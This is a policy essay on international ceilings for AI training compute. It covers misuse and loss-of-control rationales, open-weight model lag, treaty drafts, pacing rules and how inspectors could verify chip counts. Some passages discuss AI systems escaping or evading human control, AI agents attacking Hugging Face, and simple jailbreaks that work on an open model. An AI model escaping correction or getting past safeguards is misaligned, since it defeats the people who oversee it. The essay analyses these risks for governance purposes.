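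All these numbers are uncertain. Companies rarely publish their training compute, benchmarks go out of date within a few years, and developers can tune a model to do well on them. The estimates that Ho collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and he reports a criticism that progress might be up to nine times slower than one of his papers suggests. In October 2026, Tadepalli (2026) wrote in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates still differed by an order of magnitude.

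Researchers also disagree about the cause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains may come from a few methods that work better the more compute a developer uses. In its experiments, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is like this, a ceiling would slow it by keeping developers at a scale where new methods help less, which advocates of a ceiling would welcome. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the compute that matters here, and Ho thinks that better data explain much of the recent progress.

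A rate of six- to tenfold a year seems a sensible working assumption for roughly estimating where a misuse ceiling would have to be today. The companies that warned in mid-2025 that their models could help with biological weapons did not publish the models' training compute. If it was about 10^26 FLOP, the same ability would take about 7 × 10^24 FLOP eighteen months later at a sixfold rate, 3 × 10^24 at a tenfold rate, and 2 × 10^25 at a threefold rate. Assuming the six- to tenfold range, anyone who regards that degree of help as unacceptable would want a ceiling for general models of a few times 10^24 FLOP at most, which is already below the EU's figure, and would have to lower it every year.

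### Who reaches a skill first

Falling costs are also the basis of an argument against holding back the largest developers. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more people can train a model to a given level of performance as doing so gets cheaper. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders also move ahead.

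As a result, a large developer tends to discover a dangerous skill first, a mid-sized company can reproduce it some time later, and eventually an individual can too. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery and the skill's spread to malicious people the "critical period." During this period, developers can test the model and share what they learn, and governments can prepare defenses, perhaps with the model's help. By this argument, the largest developers' lead is worth protecting.

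A fixed ceiling can shorten the critical period. Suppose a skill takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and the requirement falls tenfold a year. The largest developers can afford a run of that size, but a small and careless group can afford only 10^24. Without a ceiling, the large developers have the skill now and the small group gets it in two years, so the critical period lasts two years. With a ceiling of 10^25, the large developers get the skill after one year and the small group still gets it after two, so the period shrinks to one year. With a ceiling of 10^24, both get the skill after two years and there is no critical period.

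A ceiling that fell as fast as the compute requirement would stop the small group too, if inspectors could enforce it against ever smaller training runs. But Pilz and colleagues think a long pause might need global coordination and strict oversight of computing, and that even then full control "may remain an elusive goal".

So far, though, attackers have not had to wait until they could afford to train a model themselves, because another large developer has published one first. The clearest case is in cybersecurity. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders who received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The critical period ended about four months later, in August, when the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that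 can also build complete exploits on its own.

An international ceiling would have applied to both Z.ai and Anthropic. If it had limited each to a tenth of the compute that this skill required in April, attackers would have had to wait for the requirement to fall tenfold. That takes one year if the requirement falls tenfold a year, and about two if it falls threefold a year. Attackers would therefore have gained the skill 8 to 21 months later than without the ceiling. But defenders would have had to wait too, and would have found many of those 10,000 flaws later or not at all.

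Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the defenders need the model. In cybersecurity they need it badly, because a model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair them. It helps less in biology, where Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. Governments can meanwhile build vaccine factories, stockpile protective equipment and improve the screening of DNA orders without waiting for a better model. A ceiling would therefore give defenders useful time to prepare for biological attacks, but much of that time would be wasted in cybersecurity.

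Four months was also not very long. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who works on open models, describes "Black October," a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that led him to reconsider how dangerous those models are. He took news reports that emergency response teams were strained as a sign that the system was working. Repairs can also create risks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Software companies can respond by delivering fixes faster, but a defender who finds thousands of flaws also has to get thousands of repairs onto people's computers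 before an attacker reads them.

### Models that anyone can already download

A ceiling limits future training runs, but it doesn't affect models people have already downloaded. How much this matters depends on how far those models lag behind the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking each open-weight model's score and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The real gap is probably a little longer, since companies may have had private models at that level earlier. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January.

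The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat wider. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's parameters in November, so the gap was about five months.

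These estimates may make open models look slightly closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for a test they have seen. Even ten months is short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty. Attackers also do not need a data center to use these models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

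A misuse ceiling is therefore only worth having for skills that no downloadable model already provides. It is probably too late for building exploits at roughly the level of Mythos Preview. A ceiling low enough to forbid that skill today would block many useful models, and attackers would keep the ones they have. The case of biology is less clear, and AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other abilities. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks as well. A ceiling will keep fewer dangerous skills out of public hands the longer governments wait.

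Released models also weaken the ceiling, because a developer can start from one and add a modest amount of training. The rule would have to count the compute used to train the starting model or limit additional training separately. MIRI's draft agreement takes the second approach, letting people keep using existing models, even those above the ceiling, but train them further only up to a lower limit.

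### Could cheaper measures do the same job?

Someone who takes misuse very seriously can still object that a ceiling on training compute acts at the wrong stage. Misuse mostly happens after a model is released, so it can be stopped at several points without giving up the model's benefits.

Besides refusing requests, screening customers and closing accounts, AI companies can run classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations and block harmful ones. They can also limit the riskiest abilities to trusted users and protect the model's parameters from theft. Outside the AI industry, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and screen the buyer. These checks work regardless of which AI model the buyer used, if any. Software makers can fix flaws and deliver the fixes sooner.

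These measures cost money and annoy some legitimate users, especially biologists and security researchers. A ceiling of a few times 10^24 FLOP would be a far greater burden, because it would forbid the successors of nearly every leading AI product in order to stop a tiny minority of customers. There is some evidence that the safeguards work. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques for getting around safeguards worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 but failed on the protected Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own product and a competitor's, and more skilled attackers might do better. Still, the result suggests that a careful company can make misuse much harder.

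The objection seems right for closed models. A government that wanted only to prevent their misuse should require good safeguards before considering a ban on training them.

### Open-weight and stolen models

The reply is that most of these safeguards stop working once the parameters are public. Refusal training is released with the model, but AISI points out that it is often easy to reverse. Some developers also make little effort to add safeguards. In the SaferAI evaluation, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received.

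Someone who favors less restrictive measures could answer that governments should restrict the release of dangerous models rather than their training. Companies could train as large a model as they liked, test it, and publish its parameters only if it passed. This would preserve the critical period, since defenders could use the closed version before any open release. It would also spare the many open models that pose no special danger. Open models are useful because people can run them privately, adapt them and study how they work, and defenders use them too.

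But such a rule would be hard to pass. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it. Even an American ban would not have been enough, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. A release rule therefore needs an international agreement, just as a ceiling does.

A rule against publishing models would also leave less room for error than a limit on training. Inspectors who notice a forbidden training run may be able to stop it, because a large run takes weeks or months. Publishing a model takes only a few hours, so although everyone would notice the violation at once, thousands of people might already have copies. Punishing the developer could deter others, but those copies would remain in circulation.

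Theft raises a similar problem. The parameters of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no one knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a model is gone. Companies can improve their security, but a determined intelligence service might still steal a model. For misuse by terrorists, this is less of a worry than a thief who sells or publishes the model, because a government would have good reason to keep a dangerous model to itself. A ceiling removes the risk of theft for any model that it prevents from being trained.

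Some defenses still work after a model becomes public, such as software repairs and, if nearly every supplier takes part, DNA screening. The misuse case for a ceiling is therefore strongest when a model's skills would do enormous harm, defenders could not counter them even with a head start, and the developer is likely to publish the model or fail to secure it. Help with most cybercrime does not meet these conditions, but help with engineering a pandemic pathogen may, particularly if attackers can find a supplier that does not screen its orders.

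## Where would the fear of losing control put the ceiling?

Developers screen customers, guard a model's parameters and check DNA orders after training has finished. These measures protect much less against loss of control than against misuse, because loss of control could begin inside the developer's own systems, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Companies also use new models for their own research before selling them, so a rule that applied only at release would come too late.

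### Why stop the training run itself

The fear of losing control supports both arguments for forbidding a training run instead of only requiring tests: that training the model is itself too dangerous, and that the tests are too unreliable. MIRI warns that a finished model may be impossible to contain by the time developers can test it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft agreement, adds a practical reason. If merely running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive rules.

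*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the tests as an immature science. Changing the wording of a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can anticipate every way a system might do harm. The UK AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A company can often still withdraw a model after overlooking an ability useful to criminals, but it might not be able to if it has overlooked an ability to evade control.

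A 2023 proposal for preventing "lab leaks," meaning accidents during training, separates the fear of losing control from the fear of misuse unusually clearly. It sets two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, government or international inspectors would monitor the run, test the model for dangerous abilities at several points, and be able to pause training at any time. Above the higher one, the rules would forbid training unless both a supermajority of an expert board and every party to the rules agreed to an exception.

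The proposal explicitly sets misuse aside. It leaves open the possibility that people could misuse models below the lower threshold, but suggests that evaluators can safely test those models after training, as long as their output hasn't yet reached people or vulnerable computers. It also counts compute more strictly than the laws described earlier. A run's total would include the compute used to train any earlier model that the developer builds on or uses to generate data, which would close the distillation loophole.

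### The figures in the treaty drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and require safeguards from 10^21. Its preamble names both uncontrolled systems and human misuse as dangers, so neither fear alone explains the figure. Aguirre (2025) is more concerned with control. In *Keep the Future Human*, he wants to prevent AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and he proposes hard caps on the computation used to train a system and on the computation used to run it.

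Scholefield and colleagues leave the compute threshold to national AI safety institutes. Their treaty is a compromise between forbidding a training run and testing the finished model. A developer could cross the threshold if the institutes were convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk. Evaluators would test the model at intervals during development, and governments would pause the work if the risk became too great.

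| Proposal | Date | Threshold | Stated aim | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 2023 | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, safeguards from 10^21 | Avert a disaster from uncontrolled or misused AI | Civilian and military; possession and use as well as development |
| Aguirre | March 2025 | Hard caps on both training and running compute | Prevent smarter-than-human, autonomous, general AI | Powerful general systems; controllable AI tools remain legal |
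| Scholefield and colleagues | 2025 | AI safety institutes would choose it | Reduce risks from loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use | Audits above the threshold, with a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 2025 | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring from 10^22 | Prevent premature superintelligence, mainly because of misalignment | New training and some research; existing models remain legal |

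Scholefield and colleagues list several other figures. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would reserve models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit any above 2.5 × 10^25. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest 10^24 and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25, but as the point where regulation would begin rather than a ceiling.

The two drafts with a ban at 10^24 FLOP would have different effects. Read literally, Miotti's treaty would have required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, which took more than ten times that much compute, whereas MIRI's agreement would let people keep using such models. Developers could also do more with 10^24 FLOP in 2025 than in 2023. If methods improved threefold a year, a run of that size in 2025 would match one of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023.

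### MIRI's reasons for its numbers

Under MIRI's agreement, developers would need advance approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the governing body could monitor and pause them. Smaller runs would need no approval. The agreement also invites exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

MIRI would let people continue to post-train existing models, but only with up to 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. If roughly a fifth of that went into post-training, as Erben and colleagues estimated, its post-training used about eight times MIRI's limit.

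MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. Setting the ceiling too low would sacrifice a great deal of value, but setting it too high could be disastrous. Since nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires, MIRI recommends a wide safety margin. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard.

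MIRI also thought that 2025 models might be close to having some dangerous abilities. It cited AI companies' warnings about biological and chemical weapons and anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up research inside those companies. It thought AI systems could plausibly do frontier research on their own within a couple of years. Such systems would be especially hard to regulate, because they could look for methods that need less compute.

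MIRI expected methods to improve during the one or two years before the agreement took effect, which was a reason to set the limit lower. Larger runs are easier to notice, which was a reason to set it higher, but MIRI gave this little weight. It set the lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. A run at the upper limit would cost about a million dollars.

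The right ceiling also depends on what it is supposed to prevent. Someone worried about unemployment might want no model to be better than today's, because even small improvements could put people out of work. MIRI wants to prevent only superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems. It hopes the dangerous level is above the current frontier but doesn't know how far above, so it would keep new models below the frontier as a precaution.

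MIRI acknowledges that this is still a gamble. It works only if 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins, and 10^22 FLOP remains too little even after any illegal research that inspectors fail to detect.

To improve the odds, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better methods so that the compute requirement stops shrinking. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. The transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given ability about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

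### An illustrative calculation of the margin

MIRI does not derive 10^24 from a formula, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how uncertainty can lead to a low ceiling. Suppose that loss of control becomes possible somewhere between 10^25 and 10^30 FLOP, and that the threshold is equally likely to fall in each of the five orders of magnitude in that range. There is then a one-in-five chance that it is below 10^26.

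If governments accept a 10% chance that the ceiling is above the dangerous level, they can set it a tenth of the way up the range. This is half an order of magnitude, so the ceiling is 10^25.5, or about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If methods improve threefold a year and the agreement takes two years to come into force, the dangerous system will by then need only a ninth as much compute, so the ceiling has to be about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

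In general, for a range from 10^a to 10^b FLOP, an accepted chance p, and g-fold progress a year for t years, the ceiling is

10^(a + p(b − a)) / g^t.

| Assumed range for the dangerous level | Accepted chance of crossing it | Ceiling today | Ceiling after two years of threefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 to 10^30 | 10% | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 to 10^30 | 1% | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
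| 10^24 to 10^30 | 10% | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 10^27 to 10^30 | 10% | 2.0 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 10^25 to 10^35 | 10% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

When the accepted chance is small, the bottom of the range affects the ceiling far more than the top does. If the accepted chance is 10%, lowering the bottom tenfold lowers the ceiling about eightfold, while raising the top tenfold raises the ceiling by only about a quarter. Two people who agree that the danger is probably far away can therefore want very different ceilings if one of them thinks there is a small chance that it is close.

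One can object that the range from 10^25 to 10^30 starts too low, because xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and it has not escaped human control. About a third of the assumed range is below that figure. If the range started at 5 × 10^26 instead, the same 10% would give a ceiling of about 10^27 FLOP today and 1.2 × 10^26 after two years, over 30 times higher than before.

This objection makes a ceiling at 10^24 harder to defend. But one model that stayed under control doesn't show that every run of the same size would be safe. xAI used the methods of 2025, and a developer with better methods could now build a more capable system with the same compute.

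Better training methods also make MIRI's ceiling less extreme than it looks. After two years of tenfold yearly progress, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP at the start. With threefold yearly progress, the equivalent would be only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. But at the 60-fold rate in MIRI's later estimate, it would be 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than any known training run has used. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would then fail to keep new models below the old frontier, and it would be too high by MIRI's standard.

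### Why the expected order can reverse

The fear of misuse led to a ceiling of at most a few times 10^24 FLOP for general models. MIRI's ceiling is even lower, although loss of control probably requires a more capable system than misuse does. MIRI's limit is below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, and probably far below that of the models that prompted the companies' warnings about biological weapons.

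The order reverses because a ceiling depends on how much risk people will accept as well as on where the danger probably begins. Suppose the misuse level is equally likely to be anywhere between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and governments accept a 50% chance of crossing it because they have other defenses and could recover from an attack. They would put the misuse ceiling at 10^25.5. The midpoint of the earlier range for loss of control is 10^27.5, a hundred times higher than the midpoint for misuse. But if governments accept only a 10% risk of losing control, the loss-of-control ceiling is also 10^25.5, and if they accept only 1%, it is about 10^25.05, below the misuse ceiling.

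The expected order returns if governments are equally cautious about both dangers. With a 1% limit for each, the misuse ceiling in this example would be 10^25.01, slightly below the other one. Someone who considers an engineered pandemic almost as bad as a loss of control might well want this. (The order could still be reversed if the range for loss of control started lower than the range for misuse.)

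Better evidence about control would have the same effect. If researchers could show that no system trained with less than 10^28 FLOP could escape correction, a 10% limit would put the ceiling at 10^28.2, about 500 times higher than the misuse ceiling. Better monitoring inside AI companies could also raise the dangerous level. Improvements in training methods would not change which ceiling is higher if they lowered both compute requirements at the same rate.

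The reversal doesn't apply to models trained on DNA and proteins, because the former American threshold for those models was a tenth of MIRI's ceiling.

### Compute that the ceiling doesn't count

A limit on training runs does not stop a developer from using more compute afterwards. MIRI sets a separate limit for post-training. Running a finished model is harder to regulate, because a developer can let it work longer on each problem or run many copies at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face probably got much further together than they would have separately.

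By a rough estimate, 10,000 H100s could run more than 100,000 copies of a model trained under the ceiling. A model with 40 billion parameters that learns from 4 trillion word fragments takes just under 10^24 FLOP to train, by the rule of six operations per parameter for each fragment. Running it takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10^10 for each fragment it writes. MIRI's figures imply that one H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them could in theory write 125 million fragments a second, enough for over a million copies writing 100 fragments a second each. Real systems are much less efficient, so the estimate of 100,000 assumes a tenth of that output.

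Aguirre would limit the computation used to run AI models as well as to train them. In a chapter of the same essay, *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025), he describes security features that manufacturers could build into AI chips. A chip might work only with a license that expires after a certain amount of computation, so a regulator could turn off a model by refusing to renew the license. Chips could also limit how fast a model runs, or connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster.

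Scher and colleagues would rather stop training early enough that such controls are unnecessary. This works only if existing models stay safe when people run them in large numbers and with better software, which was easier to believe in 2025 than after the incidents of summer 2026. Scher and colleagues also warn that new ways of using compute after training could weaken their agreement if governments wait too long. So a ceiling on training would limit how capable each copy is, but governments might need other rules for what a hundred thousand copies do together.

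### What a wide margin costs

A ceiling far below the frontier would also stop developers from building many useful models that pose no danger. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some of AI's benefits, end the American lead, and hurt industry and financial markets. They also think the halt might have to last decades. Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, many people would die during a long halt from diseases that AI could have cured.

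In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

MIRI argues partly that people would give up less than it seems, because they could keep today's models and get exemptions for uses such as medicine. But mainly it argues that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, a risk no government would accept from a nuclear power plant, for example.

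A rough calculation shows how much depends on that number. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even if advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, a halt that removed the whole risk would be worth a delay of about 13 years. If the risk is 1%, or if the halt removes only a tenth of it, the break-even point falls to 16 months. This leaves out future generations, whose interests would favor a longer delay, and everything AI could do besides saving lives. But it shows that people who disagree about the ceiling may mainly disagree about the probability of disaster.

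The comparison to fog also doesn't determine how wide the margin should be. Nobody can prove that 10^23 FLOP is safe either, so the same reasoning could justify an even lower ceiling. At some point the loss of useful models outweighs a small and speculative risk, and MIRI's choice of 10^24 FLOP is a judgment about where.

### Limiting the pace instead of the size

Governments could also let models grow but control how quickly one generation leads to the next. Amodei's November essay proposes this as one of five principles for legislation. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which would go on without human intervention or understanding. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

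He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. During this time, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones. Under a 60-day rule, a company that finished such a model on March 1 could not use it for this work until April 30. Its researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

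Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Researchers can still use the new model for safety and security work during those two weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The waiting period applies inside the developer, where loss of control could begin, and it doesn't require anyone to know how many FLOP are dangerous. But the delay may be short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped slowing down would gain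 a year or two. The delay is short because research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These results depend on an uncertain forecast, but this explanation is plausible.

A longer wait would do more. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, mentions an idea from the AI Futures Project that companies should do their research using only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier. annawang proposes a wait of about ten days at first, which might rise to 90. A company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version, then use that version only for safety tests until the wait ended. annawang decided against blocking further training during the wait, because companies might then submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused.

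Häggström thinks all of this is far too little. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from a system nobody can stop, a 14-day wait for each would gain 84 days. He compares the situation to driving in fog near a cliff, where the driver should stop, not slow down a little. His criticism is right if a new model could be dangerous as soon as it exists, because a waiting period still lets the company train it. But if the danger comes mainly from a fast series of improvements that nobody has time to check, a long enough wait could help a great deal.

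Amodei's fifth principle is closer to a ceiling. As Parekh describes it, the law would set capability thresholds and block the training or release of models that crossed them unless safety and security had improved to match.

OpenAI published a similar idea on the same day, November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports the reasoning that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much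 smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

OpenAI would measure progress mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word fragment equals, on average, that of a choice among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss that scaling laws predict from training compute, so a limit on it would resemble a compute ceiling. An important advantage is that the limit would still apply if a developer found a way to reach the same score with a tenth of the compute, whereas a FLOP ceiling would have to be lowered.

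However, developers can only estimate a model's perplexity before training it, and the estimate might be wrong. Faisal reports that Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed the measure, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and that it misses gains from letting a model reason before it answers. MIRI's doubts about scaling laws also apply here, because we can't tell from a score for predicting text at what point a system could escape control.

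Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal also does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a developer that took the monitoring condition seriously might have to stop. But until someone names a number for OpenAI's first limit, nobody can tell whether it would be stricter or looser than a compute ceiling.

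A compute ceiling can limit how quickly training runs grow. The 2023 "lab leak" proposal would raise its thresholds slightly every day on a published schedule, and an expert board could quickly lower them if someone discovered a more efficient way to train models. The gradual increase would prevent the huge jump that developers might make if governments suddenly removed a fixed ceiling. The schedule would still have to be slow enough for safety research to keep up.

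## What would inspectors have to verify under each rationale?

Nobody can measure the total FLOP of a training run from outside a data center, but inspectors can find chips, count them and check what they are running. A government that wants to enforce a compute ceiling therefore first has to know how many chips it takes to exceed it.

### From FLOP to chips

The number of chips needed for a training run is

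C / (r × t),

where C is the size of the run in FLOP, r is the number of useful operations one chip performs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. MIRI's figures imply that r is about 10^15 for an H100. Scher and colleagues assume that the chip works with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but faster to process, and that it reaches half its theoretical speed. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

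Scher and colleagues call this assumption realistic but optimistic. The table also shows a slower case, in which the chip uses 16-bit numbers and reaches 40% of its top speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The last column is based on 700 watts per chip in the faster case and excludes cooling and other equipment.

| Size of run | H100s for 100 days at 10^15 operations a second | H100s for 100 days at 4 × 10^14 | Power drawn by the chips (faster case) |
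|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 12 | 29 | 8 kilowatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 116 | 290 | 81 kilowatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,160 | 2,900 | 810 kilowatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 11,600 | 29,000 | 8 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 116,000 | 290,000 | 81 megawatts |

Lower utilization helps inspectors because a developer then needs two and a half times as many chips for the same run. But inspectors can't rely on developers being inefficient, so they would have to plan for the smaller chip counts. A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years.

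### Large data centers and small clusters

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can detect the buildings, the electrical substations and the waste heat. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000 chips, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Inspectors could therefore check a ceiling of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP at a modest number of large sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency already works on this scale, monitoring more than 700 nuclear facilities. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to deal with universities, small firms and cloud companies as well as the industry's leaders, because 116 H100s cost about $3.6 million at 2025 prices and can also be rented.

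A low ceiling also makes large sites harder to check. A data center with 100,000 H100s would take 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors who visited once a month would have several chances to notice the training run. The same data center could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, and only continuous monitoring would catch that.

The lower ceiling would also require more precise measurements. If inspectors can account for 99% of the computing in that data center, the remaining 1% is equivalent to 1,000 chips. Those chips would need about 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP but could reach 10^24 in 12 days, so an error that doesn't matter under the higher ceiling could let a violation of the lower one go undetected.

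Partly for this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for 100 days would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the paper's findings apply to ceilings of roughly that size or higher. They apply much less to the ceilings discussed earlier, which were at most a few times 10^24 FLOP for misuse and 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's agreement.

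Inspectors could face an equally large job under either rationale, misuse or loss of control, if the compute ceilings were equally low. Specialized biology models are the exception. A misuse ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for these models would require inspectors to look for groups of 12 chips. Training a model like AlphaFold takes about 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could complete in about 28 hours, and inspectors could not hope to find every such run. Governments would have to rely on other protections, such as screening DNA orders.

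Inspectors would also have more to verify if the ceiling had to fall as methods improved. If it fell to a third of its previous level each year, the 116 chips in the table would become 39 after one year and 13 after two. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor ordinary consumer computers if the search eventually reached them, and think it would be wrong to try.

### Misuse: each government polices its own territory

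A treaty can bind governments but not terrorists, so under a misuse ceiling each government would promise to stop forbidden training on its own territory, and the others would check that it was making a serious effort. They could usually accept less proof than in an arms control agreement, because a government has its own reasons to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. The weak points would be countries with poor enforcement or little interest in the problem.

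Inspectors would naturally start with chip sales records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of them from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from companies that build servers. Police could compare these records with the clusters that owners had declared and visit buyers who had declared nothing. Foreign inspectors would need to check only a sample. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes registering chips globally and recording each change of owner, much as governments do for cars.

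These records are incomplete. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The lower number would be enough for more than 800 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^24 FLOP each, but not quite enough for one of 10^27. A fairly large black market is therefore compatible with a high compute ceiling but not with a low one.

For rented chips, the equivalent is a customer check. Al Ramiah and colleagues borrow the idea from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to know who their customers are. A cloud company would confirm each customer's identity and count the chip-hours they use. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours, so the company could question a customer well before they reached that total.

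A cloud company can't tell from computing hours alone what a customer is doing, because running an existing model for many users could take as many hours as training a new one. At a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the company would have to question only its few largest customers, whom it probably knows well already. At 10^24 FLOP, it would have to question many more, and some would have good reasons not to explain their work.

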